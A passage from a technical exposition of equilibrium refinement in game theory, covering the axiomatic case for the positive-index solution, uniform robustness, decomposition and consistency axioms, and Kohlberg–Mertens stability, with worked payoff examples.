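Govindan and colleagues close the gap by merging invariance and robustness into one stronger axiom, uniform robustness. Let $C$ be a solution of $G$ and $U$ any neighbourhood of $C$. The axiom requires a $\delta>0$ such that, for every game equivalent to $G$, every payoff perturbation smaller than $\delta$ yields a game with a solution equivalent to a subset of $U$. Replacing "solution" with "Nash equilibrium" in the last clause gives uniform hyperstability.

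Uniform robustness implies plain robustness, since $G$ is equivalent to itself. Together with connectedness, it also implies invariance for extensions. Perturbations of size zero are allowed, so every game equivalent to $G$ must have a solution equivalent to a subset of $U$. By the theorem below, solutions are whole components, and if $U$ is small enough, the only component that can be such a solution is the one that corresponds to $C$.

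The theorem has two parts:

- The positive-index solution satisfies uniform robustness.
- Every extension that satisfies connectedness and uniform robustness selects only components with positive index.

The first part follows from the boundary argument, which gives one margin for all equivalent games. After any perturbation smaller than that margin, the indices of the components near a positive-index component still have a positive sum, so at least one of those components has positive index.

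For the second part, let $C$ be a solution that such an extension selects.

1. By connectedness, $C$ lies within a single component $D$. Let $d$ be the index of $D$.
2. If $C$ is only part of $D$, choose a point $x$ of $D$ that is not in $C$. For any $\delta$, there are an equivalent game and a perturbation smaller than $\delta$ that leave no equilibria near $D$ except some very close to $x$. None of these is near $C$, so $C$ fails. Therefore $C=D$.
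3. For any $\delta$, there are also an equivalent game and a perturbation smaller than $\delta$ that leave exactly $|d|$ equilibria near $D$, all with the sign of $d$. The same perturbation does this for every other component of $G$, and no further equilibria exist. This is the key lemma.
4. The perturbed game has finitely many equilibria, each with index +1 or −1, so it is in the base class and the index rule determines its solutions. If $d=0$, it has no equilibrium near $D$. If $d$ is negative, all the equilibria near $D$ have index −1, so none is a solution. In both cases no $\delta$ meets the requirement, so $d$ must be positive.

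The Hauk and Hurkens game, in which player 1 can stay out or enter a three-by-three game, illustrates the lemma without any duplicates. Its components have indices −1 and +2, and player 1 stays out in the component with index +2. With the small bonus that player 2 gets for R when player 1 stays out, the game has two equilibria with index +1 near that component and one with index −1 at the half-half mixture. The index rule selects only the two with index +1, so only the component in which player 1 stays out can be a solution of the original game.

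### Moving the equilibria around a component

Step 2 relies on the freedom to choose where the surviving equilibria appear. Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2023), in *O'Neill's Theorem for Games*, demonstrate this freedom with a game by Kohlberg and Mertens. The table lists player 1's payoffs on the left and player 2's on the right:

| | Player 1: L | M | R | Player 2: L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
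| **t** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **m** | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The equilibria form a closed loop of six segments, which runs from (t, L) to (b, L), (b, M), (m, M), (m, R), (t, R) and back to (t, L). Since the loop is the only component, its index is +1.

Suppose we want the profile in which player 1 mixes equally between t and b and player 2 plays L to be the only equilibrium. Add a column L′ that duplicates L, and change the payoffs in rows t and b as follows:

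| | L | L′ |
|---|---|---|
| **t** | (1+ε, 1) | (1, 1+ε) |
| **b** | (1, −1+ε) | (1+ε, −1) |

A few more bonuses of size $\varepsilon$ make t strictly better than m, and an equal mixture of L and L′ strictly better than M and R. Removing m, M and R leaves a version of matching pennies, in which player 1 wants to pair t with L and b with L′, and player 2 wants the opposite. In the only equilibrium, both players mix equally. This equilibrium corresponds to the chosen profile because L′ duplicates L. A solution that leaves out this profile therefore fails uniform robustness.

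If player 2's bonuses are reversed, so that she gets $1+\varepsilon$ at (t, L) and $-1+\varepsilon$ at (b, L′), and 1 and −1 in the other two cells, the two players want the same pairings and the game has three equilibria. Two are strict equilibria with index +1, corresponding to (t, L) and (b, L). The third is the equal mixture, which now has index −1. The same point of the loop can thus become an equilibrium of index +1 or −1, depending on how the payoffs change, so the index gives no reason to prefer some points of a component to others.

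### The proof of the key lemma

The construction replaces all the equilibria in each component with a prescribed number of points. It resembles the construction that makes a sustainable equilibrium unique, except that the latter removes fixed points far from a given equilibrium.

Govindan and colleagues first approximate the best-reply correspondence, which assigns to each profile all the best replies to it, by a continuous function that assigns to each profile an almost optimal reply. The function also gives every pure strategy positive probability. This is needed because O'Neill's method for maps shifts the value of a map slightly in a direction that one cannot choose freely. If a component lies on the boundary of the strategy space, as it does whenever some strategy has probability zero throughout, that shift may require negative probabilities. When the function's values are completely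 mixed, all its fixed points lie in the interior, so the values there can shift slightly in any direction.

Next, one chooses $|d|$ points near each component of index $d$ and redefines the function around them. Around each point, the new function is affine, keeps the point fixed, and stretches a small region onto a larger one. In one dimension, a line of slope 2 through the fixed point gives index −1, and a line of slope −2 gives +1. With several players, the index of the combined map is the product of the players' indices, so it is enough to give one player an index with the sign of $d$ and all the others +1. The new indices near each component then add up to $d$, so the Hopf Extension Theorem allows one to join the new pieces to the old function without creating other fixed points.

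The last stage turns the function into payoffs with duplicates on a fine grid, as in the theorem about uniform hyperstability. Each grid strategy receives a bonus in two parts:

- The first part makes up the difference between its payoff and the best payoff, if it is one of the grid points around the reply that the function prescribes.
- The second part is proportional to the weight that the function puts on that grid point. If a profile is not a fixed point, some player uses a grid point to which the function gives no weight, and he does better by switching.

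Near a chosen point, one divides the second part by the grid point's weight there. The bonuses on the neighbouring grid points are then equal only at the chosen point, so the equilibrium must be there. Players also copy one another's choices, as in the construction for sustainable equilibria, but here the copies don't affect anyone's payoff before the perturbation, so the enlarged game is equivalent to the original.

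### Why the theorem falls short of uniqueness

The passage introducing the theorem describes the positive-index solution as the only concept that satisfies existence, connectedness and a combination of invariance and robustness. The theorem itself is weaker, because it excludes every component whose index is not positive but doesn't require an extension to select every component whose index is positive.

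The following game shows that the difference is real:

| | l₁ | l₂ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **t** | (3,2) | (4,2) | (0,0) |
| **b** | (0,0) | (0,0) | (2,3) |

Player 1's payoffs differ between columns l₁ and l₂, so the columns are not duplicates. The game has two components with index +1: the strict equilibrium (b, r) and the interval in which player 1 plays t and player 2 divides probability between l₁ and l₂. A third component, in which both players mix between the two conventions, has index −1.

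One rule matches the positive-index solution everywhere except in this game and its equivalents, where it omits the interval. It agrees with the positive-index solution on the base class, because a game with no duplicates and infinitely many equilibria is not equivalent to any base-class game. It also satisfies existence, connectedness and invariance.

Uniform robustness could fail only if some other game had a solution that disappeared when a small perturbation led to the exceptional game. But two games that are not equivalent remain a fixed distance apart, however many duplicates one adds to each. If their equivalents could come arbitrarily close, then in the limit every pure strategy of either game would have the same payoffs as some mixture in the other, and the games would be equivalent. For every other game, one can therefore choose $\delta$ so small that no perturbation smaller than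 $\delta$ reaches the exceptional game. The rule thus satisfies uniform robustness, but it is strictly smaller than the positive-index solution.

Irrelevance excludes this rule. The strategies b and r are inferior replies to every equilibrium in the interval. Deleting them leaves a game with one row and two columns, and the interval contains all its equilibria. Existence and the theorem together imply that the interval is the solution of the small game, so by irrelevance it is also a solution of the large game.

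The same reasoning applies to every isolated equilibrium with index +1 in any finite game. By the sustainability theorem, one can add inferior replies until it is the only equilibrium. The resulting game is in the base class, where the index rule selects this equilibrium. By irrelevance, it is also selected in the original game. Proving full uniqueness this way would require showing that, for every positive-index component, adding or deleting strategies that are inferior replies to it can make it the only component with positive index. Govindan and colleagues don't address this question.

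A maximality axiom would settle the matter by requiring a concept to select every set selected by some extension that satisfies the other axioms. The positive-index solution would then be the only choice, because it satisfies the other axioms and contains every other extension that does. The minimality axiom for the base class does the opposite, selecting as little as existence and irrelevance allow. Preferring the smallest rule on one class of games and the largest on the rest looks somewhat contrived, though one could argue that minimality has already removed the equilibria that deserve rejection and that nothing more should be discarded without a reason.

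### An exact characterisation

The later paper by Govindan and colleagues contains a result that does pin down the positive-index components, using minimal sets instead of a maximal rule. It concerns the following property of a set $K$ of strategy profiles. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that, for every game equivalent to $G$, each base-class game within $\delta$ of it has an equilibrium of index +1 that corresponds to a profile within $\varepsilon$ of $K$. The components with positive index are exactly the minimal sets with this property. (One has to compare closed sets, since removing one point from an interval leaves it just as close to everything else.)

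The proof is short once we can choose where to place equilibria. Suppose $K$ is closed and contains no entire positive-index component. Each such component then has a point outside $K$. We can place near that point all the equilibria that replace the component, each with index +1, and leave only equilibria of index −1 near the negative-index components and none near the components of index 0. No equilibrium of index +1 is then close to $K$, so $K$ lacks the property. Every closed set with the property therefore contains a positive-index component. Since the positive-index components also have the property, they are the minimal closed sets with it.

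This version has fewer assumptions than the theorem about extensions. It doesn't require $K$ to be connected or to consist of equilibria, because both follow from minimality. It also refers only to nearby games in the base class, so applying it doesn't require knowing the solutions of other non-generic games. Minimality is essential because the set of all strategy profiles also has the property. The result also depends on the common bound for all equivalent games that uniform robustness requires.

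### The work that each axiom does

The theorem needs connectedness because, without it, a rule could also select unions of two or more positive-index components as solutions in games that are not equivalent to any base-class game. Such a rule would still satisfy uniform robustness, which requires only that nearby games have a solution close to one member of the union. In the game with columns l₁, l₂ and r, the rule could combine the two competing conventions into one solution.

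Without uniform robustness, an extension that satisfies connectedness could treat each individual Nash equilibrium outside the base class as a solution. Uniform robustness eliminates proper parts of components. It also eliminates components of index 0, even without the index rule, because the perturbed game has no equilibria near them.

The rule that selects every component of nonzero index, in the base class and elsewhere, satisfies existence, irrelevance, connectedness, invariance and uniform robustness, and its only fault is that it disagrees with the index rule. Only the base class therefore excludes components with negative index, and it does so through minimality, since existence and irrelevance allow a concept to keep equilibria with index −1. Someone who rejects minimality and accepts the mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes has no reason to reject the outcome in which player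 1, expecting that equilibrium, takes 3/2.

Existence is also needed. A rule could select nothing in the one-row game and its equivalents and match the positive-index solution everywhere else. It would still satisfy connectedness and uniform robustness, again because games that are not equivalent remain a fixed distance apart.

### Whether invariance and robustness are enough

Uniform robustness is harder to justify than invariance and robustness separately, so it would be better to do without it. Doing so is hard for the same reason that hyperstability differs from uniform hyperstability. The key lemma requires more duplicate strategies as the perturbation gets smaller, but deriving a contradiction from the weaker axioms requires a single equivalent game in which arbitrarily small perturbations leave no solution near the component.

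Govindan and colleagues list this as one of their most important open problems. In 2021 they conjectured that the components of nonzero index are the only connected hyperstable sets in generic game trees and, by analogy, that uniform robustness follows from invariance and robustness there. Pahl and Pimienta have since proved the first conjecture for two-player trees, which helps with the second. Solutions consist of equilibria, so if every small perturbation of every equivalent game has a nearby solution, it also has a nearby equilibrium, and every solution is hyperstable. In generic two-player trees, invariance, robustness and connectedness therefore exclude proper parts of components and components of index 0.

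Results about nearby equilibria cannot distinguish components with negative index from those with positive index, so they may not exclude the negative ones. In the game with the payoff of 3/2 for staying out, the component in which player 1 stays out has index −1. Every small perturbation of every equivalent game still has an equilibrium near this component, so the component is hyperstable. It fails robustness only because the nearby equilibrium may have index −1 and so not count as a solution. Adding a single bonus was enough to show this here, but in a general game tree, showing it requires finding an equivalent game in which arbitrarily small perturbations leave only rejected equilibria near the component.

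Pahl and Pimienta's chance move, which occasionally sends the players to a perturbed version of the game after entry, might provide one. For a component of negative index, the key lemma could supply a version in which the only equilibria that deter entry have index −1. Player 1 would then stay out only in these equilibria. The step looks plausible for simple entry games, but there seems to be no published proof for generic trees.

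For finite games in general, components of index 0 are the difficult case. Govindan and Wilson conjecture that some component of index 0 is hyperstable. Every base-class game close to any equivalent game would then have an equilibrium near that component. Since the indices of these nearby equilibria sum to 0, at least one would have index +1, and the index rule would select it as a solution. Invariance and robustness could therefore exclude the component only through nearby games outside the base class, where the index rule does not determine the extension's solutions. So if the conjecture is right, some extension that satisfies all the axioms except uniform robustness may select components of index 0.

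### Publication history

The theorem about extensions has had less exposure than the theorem about sustainable equilibria. The paper first appeared in 2020 as a working paper and as a two-page abstract in the proceedings of a conference on economics and computation. The abstract of the August 2021 revision presents the extension to all games as the second of two results. The abstract of the 2023 article in the *Journal of Economic Theory* omits it and instead presents strongly sustainable equilibria, which Govindan and colleagues show to exist in all regular games.

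*O'Neill's Theorem for Games*, published in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in May 2026, contains a stronger version of the mathematics behind the extension. The key lemma follows from its main theorem if we choose $|d|$ points near each component of index $d$ and give them all the sign of $d$. The theorem also lets us place the equilibria away from any proper part of a component, as step 2 requires. The rest of the argument takes only a few lines, so the extension theorem no longer depends on the appendix of a working paper.

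## Axioms that the positive-index solution violates

The positive-index solution satisfies every axiom discussed so far. Some other axioms, several of them quite natural, conflict with the index rule itself, even in regular games with few players and strategies.

### Unrelated games played side by side

Suppose players 1 and 2 play one game, players 3 and 4 play another, and nobody's payoff depends on what the other pair does. An analyst can describe this as two games or as one four-player game. Mertens's decomposition axiom requires the solutions of the four-player game to be exactly the products of a solution of one two-player game and a solution of the other, so the choice of description makes no difference.

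Nash equilibrium satisfies the axiom, since each player's best replies depend only on his own game. If both pairs play the Battle of the Sexes, the joint game therefore has nine equilibria, one for each combination. The index of a combination is the product of the two separate indices, because the joint Jacobian splits into two blocks:

| | (t, l): +1 | (b, r): +1 | mixed: −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(t, l): +1** | +1 | +1 | −1 |
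| **(b, r): +1** | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **mixed: −1** | −1 | −1 | **+1** |

Five of the nine equilibria have index +1. Four of these combine pure equilibria, as the axiom requires. In the fifth, both pairs play the mixed equilibrium, and its index is $(-1)(-1)=+1$. The index rule therefore selects this equilibrium in the joint game, although it rejects the mixed equilibrium in each game separately. In the published version of their paper, Govindan and colleagues note that this failure follows directly from their theorem on sustainable equilibria.

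The discrepancy grows with the number of games. If ten couples each play a Battle of the Sexes, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ joint equilibria. The index rule selects 29,525 of them, but the axiom allows only 1,024. The profile in which every couple plays its mixed equilibrium has index +1 if the number of couples is even and −1 if it is odd, although each couple behaves the same way in both cases.

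In non-generic games too, each component of the joint game is the product of one component from each game, and its index is the product of their indices. This product is positive if both indices are positive or both are negative, so the positive-index solution violates decomposition exactly when both games have a component of negative index. For example, it satisfies decomposition when the two games are Battle of the Sexes and matching pennies, because matching pennies has no component of negative index.

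The sustainability theorem implies that adding inferior replies can make the pair of mixed equilibria unique, though it can't do this for either mixed equilibrium alone. The symmetric coordination game, in which a single number $x$ describes play, shows why. The adjustment map moves play away from the mixed equilibrium but can't move it past the ends of the interval. An arrow showing this movement along a line can reverse only by shrinking to zero, which creates another equilibrium. With two couples, play is a point in a square, and an arrow in a plane can turn around gradually while keeping its length, so no other equilibrium has to appear. The added strategies can produce this turning only if they make each couple's incentives depend on what the other couple does. Otherwise the enlarged game would still consist of two separate games, and each would need a unique equilibrium of index −1,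 which is impossible.

### Strongly sustainable equilibria

If we add decomposition to the axioms for the base class and keep the rest, we must give up refinement in regular games altogether. Let $\sigma$ be any equilibrium of index −1 in a regular game $G$, and let two groups of players play separate copies of $G$.

1. The profile in which both groups play $\sigma$ has index +1, so adding and deleting inferior replies can turn it into the only equilibrium of some game.
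2. Existence requires a concept to select it in that game, and irrelevance then requires the concept to select it in the joint game.
3. By decomposition, $\sigma$ is a solution of $G$.

A solution concept that satisfies existence, irrelevance and decomposition must select every equilibrium of every regular game, including the mixed equilibrium in the Battle of the Sexes.

Govindan and colleagues introduce a refinement of sustainable equilibria, called strongly sustainable equilibria, to repair the failure of decomposition, and they prove that every regular game has one. By the argument above, this refinement violates irrelevance. To satisfy decomposition, it must exclude the pair of mixed equilibria in the joint game. But since it always selects something, it must select the same profile in the enlarged game, where that profile is the only equilibrium, even though the two games differ only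 in inferior replies.

Without the irrelevance axiom, a rule can easily satisfy both existence and decomposition. It could, for example, divide each game into its independent parts and require index +1 in every part. Each part of a regular game has an equilibrium with index +1, so the rule always selects at least one equilibrium. But if player 1's payoff from t rises by a millionth when player 3 also plays t, the game no longer divides. The rule then readmits the profile in which everyone mixes, because the profile's index is still +1 after a small change in payoffs. A convincing repair should treat almost separate games like separate ones.

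The case for decomposition is strong. Every model leaves out other games that its players play, so whether a norm can last in one village should not depend on whether the model also includes a village across the sea. The axiom is particularly hard to resist for someone who accepts Myerson's account of sustainability. If the mixed equilibrium collapses after a slight shift in behaviour, it will also collapse when two unconnected couples play it, because neither couple's play affects the other's.

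The index rule satisfies half of the axiom, since a product of solutions is always a solution, but it fails the other half, which requires each solution of the joint game to project to solutions of the separate games. *Metastable Equilibria* develops a concept that satisfies the projection requirement, even when the outsiders' payoffs depend on the insiders' choices. In the other direction, this concept satisfies only a weaker condition, that every solution of the small game contains the projection of some solution of the large one. Mertens's stable sets satisfy the whole axiom. In regular games, however, the axiom is easy for them to satisfy, because they exclude no equilibria there and the equilibria of a joint game are always products.

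### Adding players

Hofbauer's definition compares only games with the same number of players. But one can regard any two-player game as a three-player game in which player 3 has a single strategy and affects nobody. Govindan and colleagues ask what happens to sustainability if one adds such a player and then adds strategies for all three players.

Adding a bystander does not change an equilibrium's index, so an equilibrium with index −1 still cannot be made unique by adding inferior replies. It can become unique if some of the added strategies are unused best replies, as in the earlier three-player example. Player 3 starts as a bystander in that example. Adding one strategy each for players 1 and 2 and two for player 3 makes the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game the only equilibrium.

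A third player who takes an active part can have the same effect without any new strategies for players 1 and 2. Suppose three players each choose a or b:

- Player 2 gets 1 for matching player 1.
- Player 3 gets 1 for matching player 2.
- Player 1 gets 1 for matching player 2, and 2 for differing from player 3.

If player 2 is more likely to choose a than b, player 3 chooses a. Player 1 then chooses b, since avoiding player 3 is worth more to him than matching player 2, and player 2 also chooses b, a contradiction. The same argument rules out player 2 being more likely to choose b. So player 2 mixes equally. He is willing to do so only if player 1 also mixes equally, and player 1 is willing only if player 3 does too. The game's only equilibrium is therefore the one in which all three mix equally.

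If player 3's strategy is fixed at equal probabilities, player 1 expects 1 from differing from player 3 whichever strategy he chooses, so players 1 and 2 get (2,1) if they match and (1,0) if they don't. This is a coordination game, and the equilibrium in which both players mix equally has index −1. The index rule therefore rejects this equilibrium in the two-player game, even though it is part of the only equilibrium of the three-player game.

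Adding players can also eliminate equilibria in a continuum. Govindan and colleagues observe that, in a game with one row and two tied columns, any equilibrium can be made unique this way. Suppose the chosen equilibrium has player 2 playing L with probability $q$, strictly between 0 and 1. A third player chooses H or K, and player 2 gets an extra 1 for (L, H) or (R, K) and loses 1 otherwise. Player 3 gets $1/(1-q)$ for choosing H against R, $1/q$ for choosing K against L, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 wants to match and player 3 wants to avoid a match, so both must mix. Player 3 is indifferent only if L has probability exactly $q$, and player 2 is indifferent only if H and K are equally likely. Player 2's extra payoffs then average to zero, which restores the tie between the columns, but L has probability $q$ in the only equilibrium.

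How generally equilibria of index −1 can become unique when players are added remains an open question. Its importance depends on which additions one considers neutral. In these examples the new players affect the others' incentives, so a defender of the index rule can say that the additions have changed the game. But one of the axioms in Govindan and Wilson's 2025 paper is invariance to adding players who have no strategic effect on the original ones.

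### Holding some players' strategies fixed

The three-player game also shows that the index rule violates an older axiom. Brandl and Brandt report in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* that Norde, Jos Potters, Hans Reijnierse and Dries Vermeulen used this axiom in 1996 to characterise Nash equilibrium. If a concept selects a profile in a game and some players commit to their strategies in that profile, the axiom requires the concept to select the remaining players' strategies in the smaller game among them. Under a second condition, a concept may select only payoff-maximising strategies in one-player games.

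A concept with both properties selects only Nash equilibria. If all players but one are held to their strategies in a selected profile, the remaining player faces a one-player game, so his strategy must be a best reply. This holds for each player, so the profile is an equilibrium. The converse, that the concept selects every Nash equilibrium, also requires existence, because a rule that never selects anything satisfies both properties.

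In the three-player game, a concept that satisfies existence must select the profile in which everyone mixes equally. By the axiom, it must then select the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game between players 1 and 2. The same reasoning, applied to the game in which player 3 chooses H or K, implies that the concept must select every interior equilibrium of the one-row game as a separate solution.

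The axiom reasonably describes what it means for strategies to be best replies to each other, but it is a poor test of a norm. In the three-player game, players 1 and 2 would settle on matching if player 3 did not react. Player 3's reaction is why the game has no other equilibrium, and holding him to equal probabilities removes that reaction. If a norm survives because of how people would respond to departures from it, there is no reason to expect it to survive when some people stop responding. The axiom also compares games with different numbers of players, so the 1996 theorem does not apply to concepts defined only for a fixed number of players, such as two.

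### Averaging two games

Brandl and Brandt's own characterisation keeps the set of players fixed. Their solution concepts assign to each game a non-empty set of strategy profiles, and they impose three axioms:

- **Consequentialism.** If two actions of a player give everyone the same payoffs, the player can divide probability between them in any way, and deleting one of them changes nothing else.
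- **Consistency.** If a concept selects a profile in two games with the same actions, it also selects it in every weighted average of the two games.
- **Rationality.** A player with an action that is strictly better than each of his other actions, whatever the others do, plays it with positive probability.

The only concept that satisfies all three is Nash equilibrium. Every refinement must therefore violate at least one of them, or sometimes select nothing.

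The positive-index solution satisfies existence, consequentialism and rationality, if one treats it as the rule that selects every profile in a positive-index component. Copies of an action don't affect the index, and no equilibrium excludes a strictly dominant action. So it must violate consistency, and a small example suffices to show this. Let

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and write $(A,B)$ for the game in which $A$ contains player 1's payoffs and $B$ player 2's.

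| Game | Payoffs if they match | Payoffs if they differ | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3M,-M)$ | (3,−1) | (−3,1) | equal mixture only |
| $(-M,3M)$ | (−1,3) | (1,−3) | equal mixture only |
| average, $(M,M)$ | (1,1) | (−1,−1) | two pure equilibria and the equal mixture |

In each of the first two games, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to mix equally. The average of the two games is a coordination game, in which the equal mixture has index −1. The index rule therefore selects the equal mixture in the first two games but not in their average.

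The example uses only consistency and existence, so it applies to any refinement that rejects the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game. The same argument works for the Battle of the Sexes. If $A$ and $B$ are its payoff matrices, the game is the average of $(3A,-B)$ and $(-A,3B)$, and the only equilibrium of both those games is the mixed one, with probability 3/5 on t and 2/5 on l.

The positive-index solution violates consistency because the index depends on a determinant, which is not linear in the payoffs. Nash equilibrium satisfies consistency because, for a fixed profile, the equilibrium conditions are linear inequalities in the payoffs, so if they hold in two games, they hold in every average of the two. In the game $(\alpha M,\beta M)$, the equal mixture has index +1 if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have opposite signs and −1 if they have the same sign. The pairs with opposite signs fill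 two opposite quadrants of the plane, so the segment joining two such pairs may pass through a quadrant where the index is −1.

### How the axioms force Nash equilibrium

The proof that a concept can select only equilibria shows that selecting any other profile would violate rationality. It relies mainly on combining several actions into one. Suppose a player uses A and B with probability 1/2 each. Add copies A′ and B′ and shift all the probability to them, as consequentialism allows. Then swap the labels of A′ and B′. Since they have equal probabilities, the concept selects the same profile in the relabelled game. In the average of the two games, A′ and B′ both give the payoffs of a fair coin toss between A and B. They are copies of each other, so one can delete either, and the player uses the other with certainty.

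Suppose that a concept selects a profile in which some player could gain by switching to an action $a^*$. Brandl and Brandt use bundling to build a game in which every player has one action that is almost equivalent to his strategy in that profile and plays it almost all the time, while $a^*$ has probability zero. They then replace every other action except $a^*$ with a mixture that consists almost entirely of the player's bundled action. Whatever the opponents do, their behaviour is now close to the original profile, so $a^*$ is strictly dominant. Since $a^*$ has probability zero, this contradicts rationality.

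The converse generalises the example with $M$. Brandl and Brandt show that if $p$ is an equilibrium of a game, the game is an average of games in which $p$ is the only equilibrium, possibly after one removes copies of actions. The concept must select $p$ in each of these games by existence, and therefore in the average by consistency.

### Whether consistency is a reasonable demand

Brandl and Brandt motivate consistency by imagining that players choose their strategies before a coin toss decides which of two games they are playing. Their expected payoffs are then the average of the payoffs in the two games. The argument is that players who would behave the same way in either game should also behave that way when they don't know which one they are playing.

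This is persuasive for a single decision-maker. Someone who would choose the same option whether or not it rains has no reason to change his mind before seeing the weather. With several players, the argument shows only that the profile is still an equilibrium after averaging, not that the reasons for selecting it still apply. In $(3M,-M)$, players mix because an opponent would exploit a player who became predictable. In the average game, this reason no longer applies, because both get 1 if they become predictable and 0 if they mix. A population in that game that leans slightly towards one action will move further in that direction, just as in the Battle of the Sexes. Someone who wants to know which norms can last would therefore expect consistency to fail and wouldn't consider this a defect.

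The axiom is also hostile to much milder refinements. Perfect equilibrium, which Selten introduced in 1975, requires a strategy to remain optimal against some small mistakes. Brandl and Brandt give two games in which player 2 always gets 0 and player 1 gets the following:

| | Game 1: c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Game 2: c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Average: c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
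| **bottom** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The profile (bottom, c₃) is perfect in both games. In game 1, bottom is optimal if player 2 is at least twice as likely to play c₁ as c₂ by mistake, and in game 2 it is optimal if she is at least twice as likely to play c₂ as c₁. These conditions are incompatible, and in the average game top weakly dominates bottom, so the profile is no longer perfect. The positive-index solution passes this test only because it allows dominated strategies. In each of the three games, the equilibria form a single component of index +1, which contains (bottom, c₃).

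Weakening the axioms slightly does not change this assessment much. Brandl and Brandt (2023) prove in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* that a concept selects only approximate equilibria if it nearly satisfies the axioms and does not depend on the names of actions. The theorem does not require the concept to select all equilibria, so in principle it leaves room for refinements. But the index rule doesn't come close to satisfying consistency in the example with $M$. Brandl and Brandt measure the distance between two strategies by summing the absolute differences in their probabilities, so the distance is at most 2. The equal mixture is at distance 1 from either pure equilibrium, and the index rule selects nothing closer to it.

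One can also repair a concept by adding the profiles that consequentialism or consistency requires until no violations remain. Brandl and Brandt point out that this procedure turns every refinement that selects at least one equilibrium in every game back into Nash equilibrium. Applied to the positive-index solution, it restores the mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes and the equilibrium in weakly dominated strategies that motivated refinements.

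## Stable and essential sets from backward induction and invariance

The positive-index solution extends a rule for regular games to all games, so anyone who rejects that rule needs another starting point. Kohlberg and Mertens suggested one in 1986, when they asked for solutions that respect backward induction and do not depend on how one describes a game. Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson have since proved a series of theorems based on this idea, using axioms that include no rule for regular games. Solutions that satisfy these axioms contain stable sets or, under stronger axioms, are components of nonzero index.

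### Quasi-perfect equilibrium

If players observe every earlier move, backward induction simply finds the best last action, then the best action before it, and so on. Otherwise, the usual substitute is sequential equilibrium, which requires players' beliefs to be limits of those that arise when everyone makes small mistakes.

Sequential equilibrium still allows a player to follow a weakly dominated plan in the rest of the tree. Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme defined in 1984, rules this out. Each player chooses actions that are optimal against small mistakes by the others, but assumes he will make none himself later on. In Selten's perfect equilibrium for trees, players also allow for their own future mistakes.

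A voting game by Mertens shows why this matters. Two players vote secretly on which of them will perform an easy task, and both get 1 if it is done correctly and 0 otherwise. If both vote for the same person, that person does it. If each votes for himself, one of them is picked at random to do it and isn't told how he was picked. If each votes for the other, an outsider does it and never slips. A player who will do the task correctly never loses by voting for himself, and he gains if the other player also votes for himself and might slip. Voting for oneself is therefore the only admissible choice, and both players make it in the quasi-perfect equilibrium. But a player who thinks he is at least as likely to slip as the other prefers to vote for the other. If the players agree about how likely each is to slip, at least one of them has this preference, so every perfect equilibrium of the tree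 uses a dominated strategy.

Govindan and Wilson base their 2025 backward-induction axiom on quasi-perfect equilibrium. They would have preferred sequential equilibrium, which they consider the mildest version of backward induction, but their proof requires the stronger quasi-perfect equilibrium. The two concepts coincide when payoffs are generic, but the proof places generic games inside larger games whose payoffs may not be generic.

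### What each version of stability repairs

Let $\eta$ give the minimum probability with which each player must use each pure strategy. The pairs $(\eta,\sigma)$ in which $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the game with these minimum probabilities form a graph above the space of possible $\eta$. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) call a closed set of equilibria stable if the game has an equilibrium close to the set for every small $\eta$, and no proper closed subset has this property.

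Such a set can be disconnected, and it can also violate backward induction. Hillas and Kohlberg cite a game by Faruk Gul in which one such set does not give the same outcome as the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the only one that is also an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the tree. Kohlberg and Mertens had also considered a larger class of perturbations, but that version allows dominated strategies. Philip Reny and John Hillas independently found a class in between, which restores backward induction and keeps admissibility. But its solutions depend on whether two agents who never both move in the same play of the game count as one player or two. *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Hillas 1990) also proposes perturbing the best-reply correspondence instead of the strategies. According to Hillas and Kohlberg, this met the original requirements, apart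 from a problem with invariance and an error in the proof about forward induction.

Mertens's reformulation identifies what the 1986 definition lacks. In a proper equilibrium, more costly mistakes are much rarer, and which mistakes are costly depends on how everyone plays. To find one near a set, we need mistakes that fit the equilibrium they lead to:

$$\eta = g(\eta,\sigma),$$

where $g$ is the rule that assigns probabilities to mistakes. The 1986 definition guarantees an equilibrium for each $\eta$ separately, but not a pair that solves this equation. Mertens therefore requires the projection from the graph to the space of mistakes to be essential, which means that one cannot deform it, while holding its boundary fixed, into a map that misses part of the space. The equation then has a solution for every continuous $g$, and the set contains a proper equilibrium.

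Mertens also replaced minimality with a connectedness condition on the graph, and he defined essentiality through cohomology, a tool from algebraic topology, because the simpler definition by deformation is not invariant to duplicate strategies. In effect, one counts each equilibrium near the set as +1 or −1, and the total must be the same nonzero number for almost all small mistakes. The decomposition axiom restricts the arithmetic one may use for this count. Counting modulo 2 is possible, but it would discard sets with a total of 2 for no apparent reason, so Govindan and Wilson count in rational numbers.

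Van Damme's game, in which player 1 can stay out for a payoff of 2, is an example:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | (2,2) | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| **U** | (3,3) | (0,2) | (3,0) |
| **D** | (0,0) | (3,2) | (0,3) |

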